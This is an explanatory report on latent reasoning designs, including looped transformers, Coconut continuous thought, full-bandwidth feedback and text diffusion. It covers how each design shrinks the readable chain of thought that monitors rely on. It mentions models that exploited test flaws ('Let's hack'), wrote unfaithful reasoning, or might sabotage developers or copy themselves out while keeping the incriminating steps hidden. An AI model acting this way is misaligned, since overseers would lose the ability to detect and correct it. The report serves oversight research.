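# Latent and recurrent reasoning in AI models: assessing, disclosing and limiting the loss of readable reasoning

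## Why language models write out their reasoning

Chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer and then reads back as input. Most leading AI models use it to solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and planning. The text is mostly ordinary language, so developers and monitoring software can check it for signs of error or misconduct. Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it down. When it replaces the text, people often call it "neuralese". Every language model does some latent reasoning, but certain designs allow much more. A developer who adopts one of these designs may get a cheaper or more capable model but lose part of the readable record. How much that loss matters depends on why models write out their reasoning.

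### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token of its input into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, and *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its parts. Each transformer layer has an attention step, in which every position collects information from itself and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. This run through the layers is called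 a forward pass. The model then appends the chosen token to its input and runs again, one pass per token, until it produces a token that marks the end.

A layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the model has to fit the steps into its layers in order, so the number of layers limits how many it can complete in one pass. A longer input does not raise this limit, because it adds positions that are processed in parallel, not layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a transformer as doing a vast amount of parallel computation in one pass but only a limited amount of serial computation.

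When a standard transformer processes a new token, each layer can use vectors from earlier positions, but only those produced by lower layers. The output of layer 30 is available to layer 31 and never to layer 1. Only the chosen token passes from the last layer back to the first, so the next pass cannot simply continue where the previous one stopped. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point, which is the central technical argument of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

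### Carrying a result forward in writing

The problem ((3 + 4) × 6 − 2) ÷ 5 takes four operations, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before. Suppose a small model has enough layers for only two of these operations in one pass. If it has to answer immediately, it gets as far as 42 before it runs out of layers, so its answer will be a guess. If it writes "42" instead, the next pass takes that number as input and can use all the layers again. Only (42 − 2) ÷ 5 remains, which takes two operations, so the model can now produce the answer, 8.

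Larger models can do a sum this short without writing out the steps, but they still fail on long enough expressions. Feng and colleagues proved this for arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Whatever the number of layers, some expressions are too long for a transformer to evaluate directly, unless its size grows far faster than the length of the input. Yet a transformer with only five layers can write out the complete solution, one operation at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that, without written steps, the number of layers limits how much serial computation a transformer can do, and that writing T steps raises this limit to T.

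These results describe what happens as inputs grow and give no figure for any particular model. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers trained from scratch. The task amounts to applying a list of rotations, in order, to an object that can stand in 60 orientations, and naming the final one. Without written steps, a two-layer model kept track of about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110, however long the list was. The models therefore did have a limit, but it was higher than one rotation per layer, presumably because a layer can combine several neighbouring rotations at once. Models that wrote down the running result solved every length tested, up to 128. When the experimenters replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about one in 60, the rate of blind guessing.

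### Need and tendency

A language model may write out its reasoning for two reasons, which Korbak and colleagues call necessity and propensity. It may need to, because the task has more dependent steps than it can complete in one forward pass. Or it may do so out of habit from training, although it could have reached the same answer without it.

The same model can need its written reasoning for some problems and not for others. In a study by He and colleagues, four open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) finished their reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with filler text and forced the models to answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, it fell by 82 points for the only model with a reported figure. The models still answered 13% to 33%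 of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model had the highest share. They didn't need the written reasoning for those problems, either because they could calculate the answer quickly or because they recalled it.

The drop may somewhat overstate the need for written reasoning, since answering without a long text first is unfamiliar to a model used to producing one. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an older experiment that is less open to this objection because the researchers trained the model to answer directly. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of a set of math word problems with intermediate steps and 5.2% after training to answer without them.

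Written reasoning is a more reliable basis for oversight when a model needs to write it than when it only tends to. A model that cannot do a task without notes must put something relevant into them, whereas a tendency can fade. Korbak and colleagues write that this might happen if a training penalty on long reasoning teaches a model to skip important steps, or if a model learns that somebody monitors its text. On easy tasks, the text may also be a justification composed after the fact. For that reason, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade written reasoning only on tasks hard enough to require it.

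A model's architecture mainly affects how much it needs to write out its reasoning. How long a model can compute before it must write depends largely on its number of layers and on whether information can return to the lower layers by any route other than a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that adding such a route would make long reasoning possible inside the model and weaken the expectation that it must think out loud. Ordinary further training does not change this limit on unwritten computation. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a formal measure of the limit that an assessor can calculate before training begins. They acknowledge that it misses training choices that make the text much harder to read.

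A model's tendency to write out its reasoning comes mostly from training, as does the readability of the text. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, so its notes use words in much the way people do. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers, so the text only has to help the model reach them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that the first stage still shapes the text more, but that this may change if developers scale up reinforcement learning considerably. Architecture also affects what training can do. A design that allows more internal computation does not stop a model from writing, but it gives training the opportunity to move work out of the text.

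### Legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

A model that needs to write out its reasoning must pass some information through the text, but that information may not be useful to an overseer. Its usefulness depends on other properties, which are easy to confuse.

Reasoning is legible if a person can read and understand it. Emmons and colleagues score legibility by asking whether the user who posed the question could follow the text, in the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, occasionally switched to Chinese when the user was writing in another language. Such a switch lowers the legibility score even if the reasoning is complete. All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged above 97%.

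Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions a professor who favours option B, and the model changes its answer to B for this reason, but its written reasoning gives a factual argument for B without mentioning the professor. That reasoning is legible but unfaithful. Faithfulness is hard to establish because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet interpret the internal computation well enough to compare the text with it.

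Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing, including whether it is misbehaving. If a model writes that it will trick the user into granting it root access (full control of the computer), any competent reader can see the plan. Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring in this way even if it omits much of the rest of the computation.

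Good results on one property do not guarantee good results on the others. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, while analysing computer code, claimed that embedded null characters (which mark the end of a piece of text) would cause a memory overflow. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Over 59 cases, the jury's verdict was exactly right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Yet interventions on the model's internal vectors had given some evidence that a reasoning step stated in the text influenced the model's verdicts.

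In a second study by the same group, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority. However, seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the text remained unverified. Both studies are small, and the first concerns technical correctness, not misconduct. Still, they show that a developer who reports one of these properties has not established another.

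### The joint paper of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues brought these strands together in a position paper with 41 authors, who wrote as individuals and not on behalf of their employers. Those employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The authors included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Four other experts endorsed the paper: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

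Their case for monitoring begins with how developers train reasoning models. Developers usually reward the final answer and don't grade the chain of thought directly, so training discourages signs of bad intent more in the answer than in the reasoning. Models that exploited flaws in their tests or obeyed malicious instructions on a website often wrote openly about it in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Researchers had also used the reasoning to notice undesirable goals before a model acted on them and to discover that an evaluation was faulty.

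The argument about need also applies to more serious cases. A model that sabotages its developer's work or copies itself to an outside server would probably have to plan at length, and a standard transformer has to use the text it writes to do that. Korbak and colleagues left open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning. They also acknowledged that the text could contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stayed inside the model. When a task doesn't require a chain of thought, a harmless-looking one is weak evidence of safety.

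"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because several ordinary development decisions could end it. More reinforcement learning may cause the text to drift from normal language. Developers may also train the reasoning to be short or inoffensive, and it may then reflect the model's decisions less well. Even rewards on the final answer can shape the reasoning indirectly, since the same parameters generate both.

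The remaining danger the authors listed was architecture. They warned that models that can take more dependent steps in their internal vectors might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. The safety advantage would then disappear, even if no one had trained the models to conceal anything. The authors did not treat all such designs as equally harmful, and they asked researchers to find out how much different architectures reduce monitorability and whether hybrids could keep part of the reasoning visible.

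Their requests to developers were correspondingly moderate. They asked developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (documents that report a model's tests, risks and safeguards), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should weigh whether to proceed and, if it deploys the model, record the decision in the system card. If monitorability declined during training, the developer might return to an earlier version of the model. They also accepted that a small loss of monitorability could be justified if the training method that caused it made the model's behaviour dramatically safer, and cautioned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form might rule out better safety measures.

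The paper sets no standard for making these decisions. It says it is unclear how much monitorability is enough in a given domain, and it names no loss that would be too large. In September 2026, an anonymous source claimed that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a design that allows more unwritten reasoning, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). By then Pachocki, who had signed the paper, was defending the model as OpenAI's chief scientist. If the readability of a model's reasoning depends partly on a design choice, how should developers and those who oversee them judge that choice?

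## Recurrent-depth models, which loop their layers before each token

A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it chooses each token. It can therefore complete a longer chain of dependent steps without writing them out than an ordinary transformer with the same layers can. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

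### From input to token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe a clear example of the mechanism, the 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn, in their NeurIPS paper *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn's first two layers turn the input tokens into a set of vectors, e. A block of four layers then runs r times, and the last two layers turn the result into the next token in the usual way.

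The repeated block works on a second set of vectors, called the state. The state starts as random numbers, s₀, and each loop replaces it with a new one:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

R is the four-layer block, which uses the same parameters in every loop, so only the state changes. Each loop also receives the processed input e, which stabilizes the calculation and helps it reach the same result regardless of the random starting state.

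The number of layers that the vectors pass through before a token appears is the effective layer count:

effective layers = opening layers + r × block layers + closing layers

Huginn runs 2 + 4r + 2 layers before each token, where r is the number of loops. That makes 8 layers with one loop, 20 with four, 36 with eight, 132 with 32, and 260 with 64. According to Geiping and colleagues, a chain of 132 layers can be longer than those in even the largest ordinary transformers.

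Looping could let a model write down less of its reasoning. In the earlier example of ((3 + 4) × 6 − 2) ÷ 5, a small model with enough layers for two operations had to write "42" before it could finish. If it could run the same layers twice, it might complete all four operations and write only "8".

### Training for a variable number of loops

Geiping and colleagues wanted a single model to work at many loop counts, so they drew the number of loops at random throughout training. The draws averaged 32, with most lower and a few much higher. Training normally traces each error back through every step of the calculation, which takes a lot of memory when there are many loops, so they traced errors through only the last eight loops. They trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics, using 4,096 processors for about ten days.

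Two earlier attempts had failed. In the first, repeated mixing between positions left the model with the same vector for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The researchers solved these problems by changing how the model rescales its vectors and by training it in smaller steps. The second failure matters when assessing a design, because a model may not use the loop in its architecture.

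Whoever runs the trained model can choose r. The table gives Huginn's accuracy on SciQ (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending for a passage) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects). Random guessing would score 25% on each.

| Loops (r) | Effective layers | SciQ | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0% | 43.5% | 23.4% |
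| 8 | 36 | 92.1% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9% | 64.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

The scores rise quickly at first and then level off, sooner on easier tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 42% with 32 loops. It also wrote out its steps in that test, so the result depended on both the loops and the text.

The model can also stop early. After each loop, the software compares the prediction for the next token with the prediction from the loop before, and stops looping when the two hardly differ. On MMLU questions, Huginn ran an average of 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

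To separate the effect of looping from that of the data, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that had the same number of parameters but ran its block only once. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10% of the GSM8K problems and the twin 2%. The gap was proportionally smaller on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, where Huginn scored 81% and the twin 73%. Huginn takes more computation to train than its twin, about as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model of that size, scored 59% on MMLU after the same number of tokens, compared with Huginn's 31%, but the two were close on GSM8K. Their training data differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that looping helps more with calculation than with knowledge.

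### Later looped language models

ByteDance's Ouro models loop their entire stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, began training with eight loops but cut the number to four after training became unstable. The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82% on the MATH-500 problems, against 60% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The larger one matched or beat ordinary models of up to 8 billion parameters on most reasoning tests. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of looping either, because the models had different training data.

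Ouro has a small trained component, the exit gate, that estimates after each loop whether another is worthwhile. Ouro reached 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, about one point below its score with all four loops. Raschka points out that the released software runs all four loops and only then selects an output, so the gate saves no computation there.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) describes a looped model that runs its layers twice and is meant for practical use as an agent. The developers found that further passes added little, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 64% on a harder version of MMLU, against 52% for the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B. The developers had also improved their training data, so the difference may not be due to looping alone.

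| Model | Parameters | Stored layers | Loops | Effective layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | 32 (training average) | 132 | 0.8 trillion |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | 96 | 7.7 trillion |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 | 7.7 trillion |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion, without embeddings | 22 | 2 | 44 | 28 trillion |

The largest looped models that Raschka reviews have up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings and run the middle half of their layers twice. They come from a September 2026 paper on a design called SMELT.

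### What a loop adds and what it costs

Repeating a layer gives a model more computation but does not increase how many facts it can store. Zhu and colleagues trained small looped and ordinary models to memorise invented biographies, and both kinds stored about two bits per parameter.

Loops do help a model combine what it has learned. In a second experiment, models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a three-layer model was right 11% of the time. Running the three layers four times raised this to 92%. An ordinary model with twelve different layers, which does the same amount of computation, was right 35% of the time.

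For general text prediction, however, a repeated layer is worth less than a new one. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared 116 training runs in which every model had 20 effective layers but repeated its middle block one, two, four or eight times. They summarised the results in a formula for the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well after training on as many tokens:

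equivalent parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block. The exponent would be 1 if loops were as good as new layers and 0 if they were useless. With an exponent of 0.46, four loops make the block count for 1.9 times its size and eight loops for 2.6 times, although the computation in the block grows fourfold and eightfold. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. Tracing errors through only the last few loops, as Huginn's developers did, lowered the exponent to 0.38.

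In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found that each increase in the number of loops helped less, and that at very high loop counts the models got worse or training became unstable. They trained models of up to a billion parameters and tried as many as 32 loops on the smallest. In a 300-million-parameter model, doubling the number of real layers gave better predictions than looping with about the same training compute, even when each loop had its own small adjustments.

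The SMELT results are more favourable to looping. According to Raschka, its developers estimate that looping reduces the training computation needed for a given quality by 6.8% to 18%. They made the layers narrower to offset the computation added by the second pass, then added "experts", sub-networks of which each token uses only a few. The looped model therefore kept as many parameters as the ordinary one, whereas the looped models of Schwethelm and colleagues had fewer. This probably explains much of the disagreement. Looping seems to be worthwhile when a developer can replace the lost parameters without adding much computation.

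Looping also slows generation. Each loop can't start until the one before it finishes, so the time to generate a token grows in proportion to the number of loops. Ekbote and colleagues improved a variant that avoids this delay by giving each loop the preceding loop's result from the previous token. That result is already available, so all the loops for the new token can run at the same time.

A looped model saves memory by storing fewer parameters, but it loses some of that saving because each loop normally needs its own cache of attention vectors for all earlier tokens. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) ran the Nanbeige model on Apple computers and found that the second pass effectively doubled its peak attention memory.

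### What an observer can still read

A looped model still produces ordinary tokens and can write a chain of thought, as the reasoning versions of Ouro and the Nanbeige model do. Raschka argues that looping does not by itself hide this text. He adds that shorter reasoning need not be a warning sign, because a more capable model makes fewer false starts. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much harder to interpret for that reason.

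Looping lets a model perform more dependent steps between two tokens, so fewer tasks require it to write out intermediate results. The text can remain fluent and accurate while more of the reasoning happens inside the loop. Experiments with monitors are needed to show whether this makes misconduct harder to catch.

### Loops compared with added layers

Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern about oversight but consider thinking in a loop "not dissimilar" from what already happens in the middle layers of any transformer. For a modest loop, this is largely right. The Nanbeige model passes its vectors through 44 layers, counting repeats, before each token, as does an ordinary model with 44 different layers. In both, a result from the 44th layer can reach the first only as a written token. Anyone who accepts the ordinary model therefore has little reason to reject the looped one for its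 depth alone.

Models of equal depth can still differ in ability, though. In the arithmetic experiment, which called for many unwritten steps, the looped model did far better than an ordinary one of the same depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) also reports that loops had 1.19 times the effect of added layers on basic reasoning tasks. Both results come from small models. If they hold for larger ones, looping would be weaker than added layers in general but stronger at the kind of work that a model would otherwise have to do in text.

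Loops are also much easier to add than layers. To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to train and store more parameters. An ordinary model with Huginn's width and 132 layers would have about 50 billion parameters, and its depth would be fixed. Huginn's operator can raise the model from 20 effective layers to 132 by changing one setting. An assessor can therefore tell little from a published parameter count or layer count about how long such a model can compute before it writes. The assessor needs to know the highest number of loops the developer will allow, because tests with fewer loops may understate what the model can do.

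Developers can also add loops to a finished model. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) evaluates several ordinary models converted this way. Results so far give no reason to expect unlimited depth from looping. The Nanbeige LLM Lab found that conversion worked significantly worse than training with the loop from the start. Ouro's scores fall when it runs more loops than it had in training. On a set of olympiad problems, its larger reasoning model scored 76% with four loops and 39% with eight. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes Huginn, which uses up to 64 loops, as the deepest looped transformer in the research literature, and notes that loop counts have not necessarily risen since.

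The comparison with added layers no longer holds if results from a late loop can reach an early loop on the next token. This can be a side effect of saving memory. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's attention vectors while generating text, which cut the cache to a quarter of its size and left the GSM8K score almost unchanged. But the first loop on a new token can then use what the fourth loop computed on earlier tokens, which an ordinary transformer does not allow. Geiping and colleagues likewise tried starting the loop for one token from the previous token's final state. With either change, a calculation can continue from token to token without passing through the text, and the effective layer count no longer limits its length. The parallel loops that Ekbote and colleagues studied also pass vectors between tokens, but always to a later loop, so the chain still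 ends after the last one. An assessor therefore needs to know how many loops the model runs, which vectors it keeps after choosing a token, and where it uses them next.

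## Continuous thoughts, text diffusion and messages in vectors

An ordinary transformer can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. Several designs can also pass vectors, whether from one step of an answer to the next, from one agent to another, or from one session to a later one.

A vector can hold far more information than a token. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, estimate that a token holds about 15 bits and a vector of 2,560 numbers holds 40,960 bits. These figures are storage capacities, and a trained model may use only a small part of them.

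### Continuous thought

A continuous thought is an internal vector that a model takes as its next input in place of a written token. The best-known method is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After reading a question, a Coconut model switches to a latent mode, in which it feeds the vector from its last layer straight into its first layer instead of converting it into a token, as an ordinary model would. It repeats this a fixed number of times, then switches back and writes the answer. To work out ((3 + 4) × 6 − 2) ÷ 5, a model with too few layers to finish in one pass could feed itself a vector that stands for 42 without writing the number.

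Nobody knows what the right vector for a reasoning step looks like, so developers cannot train the model on examples of good vectors. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and remove them in stages. The model first learns from complete solutions. The next stage replaces the first written step with one or two vectors, the stage after that replaces the first two steps, and so on until only vectors stand between the question and the answer. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the training loss at stage k as

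Lₖ = −log p(sₖ₊₁, …, s_M | x, hₖ)

Here x is the question, hₖ is the internal state that replaces the first k steps, and sₖ₊₁ to s_M are the remaining written steps. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help the model predict it but do not have to summarise the deleted steps.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used the GSM8K math problems and two logic tasks, ProntoQA and ProsQA, in which the model must link statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus" to decide what category something belongs to. ProsQA has more misleading branches than ProntoQA.

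| What the model does before answering | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Reads pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged training, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

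On the math problems, Coconut recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning while generating a third as many tokens. It did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues attribute to a kind of parallel search, in which one vector holds several possible next steps and the model rules out the bad ones later. When they made the model switch to words after one or two vectors, it did spread its probability over several branches.

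In the last two rows of the table, models that went through the same stages but received no vectors did almost as well on ProsQA, which suggests that the training explains more of Coconut's success there than the vectors do. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) repeated the experiments and stopped the latent reasoning early. On both logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no vectors. The researchers then trained models to answer directly, with written reasoning or with vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. Coconut's advantage over direct answers on the logic tasks disappeared. The models may still search while they read the question, but they don't need the vectors to succeed on these tasks. On GSM8K they did need the vectors, and written reasoning was still more accurate.

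CODI, a successor from 2025, trains one model to reason both in writing and in vectors, learning the two together. It pushes the model's internal state at one key token when reasoning in vectors towards its state at the same token when reasoning in writing. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, CODI solved 56% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 59% for written reasoning and 36% for Coconut, for which an earlier study had reported 45%. In small models, continuous thought can therefore be nearly as accurate as short written reasoning. None of these experiments involves the long reasoning that frontier models write.

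Other successors change what goes back into the model. Soft Thinking (2025) feeds back an average of the vectors for all candidate tokens, weighted by their probability, so the model doesn't have to choose one. PonderLM-2 (2025) introduces vectors during pretraining and alternates them with ordinary tokens, doubling the input length. Abstract CoT (2026) lets the model reason in a set of new symbols with no assigned meaning.

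With pure continuous thought, an observer can read only the question, the answer and any steps the model still writes. Researchers with access to the model's internals can translate a vector into the tokens it most resembles. Hao and colleagues found that the translation of the first vector a model produced for a math problem often matched an intermediate result.

### Filler and pause tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, and pause tokens, which are special symbols added to give the model more computation, also let a model compute for longer without writing anything meaningful. Unlike continuous thoughts, they only make the input longer. They are the same symbols whatever the model has just calculated, so they don't carry any results back to the first layer.

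Fillers therefore add parallel computation without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. According to Hao and colleagues, earlier experiments found them useful mainly for problems that split into parallel parts. On GSM8K, pause tokens alone gave GPT-2 no benefit. With pause tokens and staged training, it scored 24%, ten percentage points lower than with the vectors. This gap is a fair estimate of how much feedback contributed.

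In Abstract CoT, the model chooses which symbols to write, and its choices carry information back to the first layer, though the symbols may look like fillers in a log. An assessor who finds seemingly meaningless tokens in a model's reasoning should check whether the sequence is fixed in advance.

### Full-bandwidth transformers

Coconut replaces written tokens with vectors. The design that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* keeps the tokens and sends a vector along with each one. After choosing a token, the model combines it with the last layer's vector to form the next input:

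next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the vector from the last layer, e is the vector for the chosen token, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number on the token's side into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two sides number by number. The token thus determines how much of each part of the internal vector gets through. The model does this for every token it generates, which adds less than 1% to the computation.

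The model still writes ordinary text, but it no longer has to put an intermediate result into words to continue working on it in the lower layers. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't lengthen the total chain of computation, since an ordinary transformer that writes T tokens with L layers also completes about T × L layer steps in sequence. But the ordinary model's chain has to pass through a written token after every L steps, while the full-bandwidth model's chain can run through the vectors from the first generated token to the last. Sheffield and colleagues count such a chain as hidden even when the model produces text alongside it, and they say this design could greatly increase hidden depth.

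Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning (training to follow requests), the best-trained one solved 70.7% of the GSM8K problems with the feedback on and 68.1% with it off. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1%. The gain was modest, and the full-bandwidth model used about one and a half times as much computation per token in training.

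Before instruction tuning, the feedback often shortened the written reasoning. The effect was weaker after tuning, possibly because the models were imitating solutions that ordinary models had written. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes CoT monitoring harder and suggest tools that read the vectors directly.

A saved transcript still has some value in a later investigation. The vectors depend on the tokens, so an investigator with the model can recompute them. In a test on four math solutions, three passes over the complete text rebuilt the model's stored attention states to within about 1.2%, and the rebuilt states gave the same most likely next token 99.9% of the time. The investigator would still need to interpret the recomputed vectors.

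### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model writes a whole block of text at once and then revises it. It learns by restoring human-written text that its developers have corrupted. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in a Google DeepMind model built on Gemma 4, an ordinary language model.

DiffusionGemma starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens. In each pass, it predicts a token for every position at once, and each prediction can use information from the positions before and after it. The software keeps the tokens the model is confident about and replaces the uncertain ones with random tokens. The process ends when the predictions are confident and stop changing, usually after 12 to 16 passes, with an upper limit of 48. The finished block then joins the prompt, and the model starts on the next block.

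The discarded guesses are not entirely lost. Each pass also hands the next one a self-conditioning vector for every position:

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W_E

Here ℓ is the model's scores for all possible tokens, and τ is a setting that sharpens or flattens them. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and W_E contains the vector for each token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the result is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog", the same kind of average that Soft Thinking uses. The next pass transforms this average and adds it to the vector for the token currently on the canvas. A new block starts with these averaged vectors set to zero, so the hidden chain ends with each block and only text carries over.

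Two open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, instead carry only tokens (some of them masked) from one pass to the next, so an observer can read every draft. At the other extreme, Plaid refines noisy vectors that become text only at the end.

The self-conditioning vectors in DiffusionGemma can largely be translated into tokens. Engels and colleagues limited each vector to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the final word, a similar word or a neighbouring one. So the model made little use of its vectors' capacity to carry more than these tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on how DiffusionGemma builds the vectors and could change with other designs or a lot of reinforcement learning.

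Readable drafts may still be hard to follow. The model can write a conclusion first and fill in the argument later, and any token can change between passes. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even token-only diffusion will produce less legible reasoning than writing from left to right, although their measure does not penalise it.

### Messages and memories in vectors

AI agents normally exchange text when they work together and store text when they keep notes between sessions, but they could use vectors for both. Hao and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which models debated through vectors, and earlier "recurrent memory" models that pass vectors from one segment of a long document to the next.

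The layers that send and receive a vector matter for oversight. Suppose an ordinary transformer reads a report and passes its stored attention states to another copy of itself, which uses them in the same layers. The second copy saves time but receives nothing it could not have computed from the report, so an overseer who has the report has the full input. If the first agent instead sends a vector from its last layer and the second receives it at its first layer, the second continues a calculation that neither has written down. A third agent can continue from there. Sheffield and colleagues therefore measure the longest such chain across the whole group of agents, and treat chains of vector memories the same way. They find vector memory somewhat less worrying than Coconut because the loop runs more slowly.

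A model can also store information in its own parameters. In test-time training, the software adjusts the parameters while the model works on an answer, and later steps use the adjusted parameters. Sheffield and colleagues are much less worried about most such schemes than about Coconut. The exception is a variant that trains the model in advance to make its adjustments useful for later steps, because this rewards the model for storing information in a form that nobody can read.

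Mamba and DeltaNet, two alternatives to standard attention, carry a running summary in vectors from token to token. The summary can be computed for all tokens in relatively few sequential steps, although carrying it forward looks like the same kind of loop. Sheffield and colleagues count this design as a moderate increase in hidden depth.

### Why these designs are hard to train

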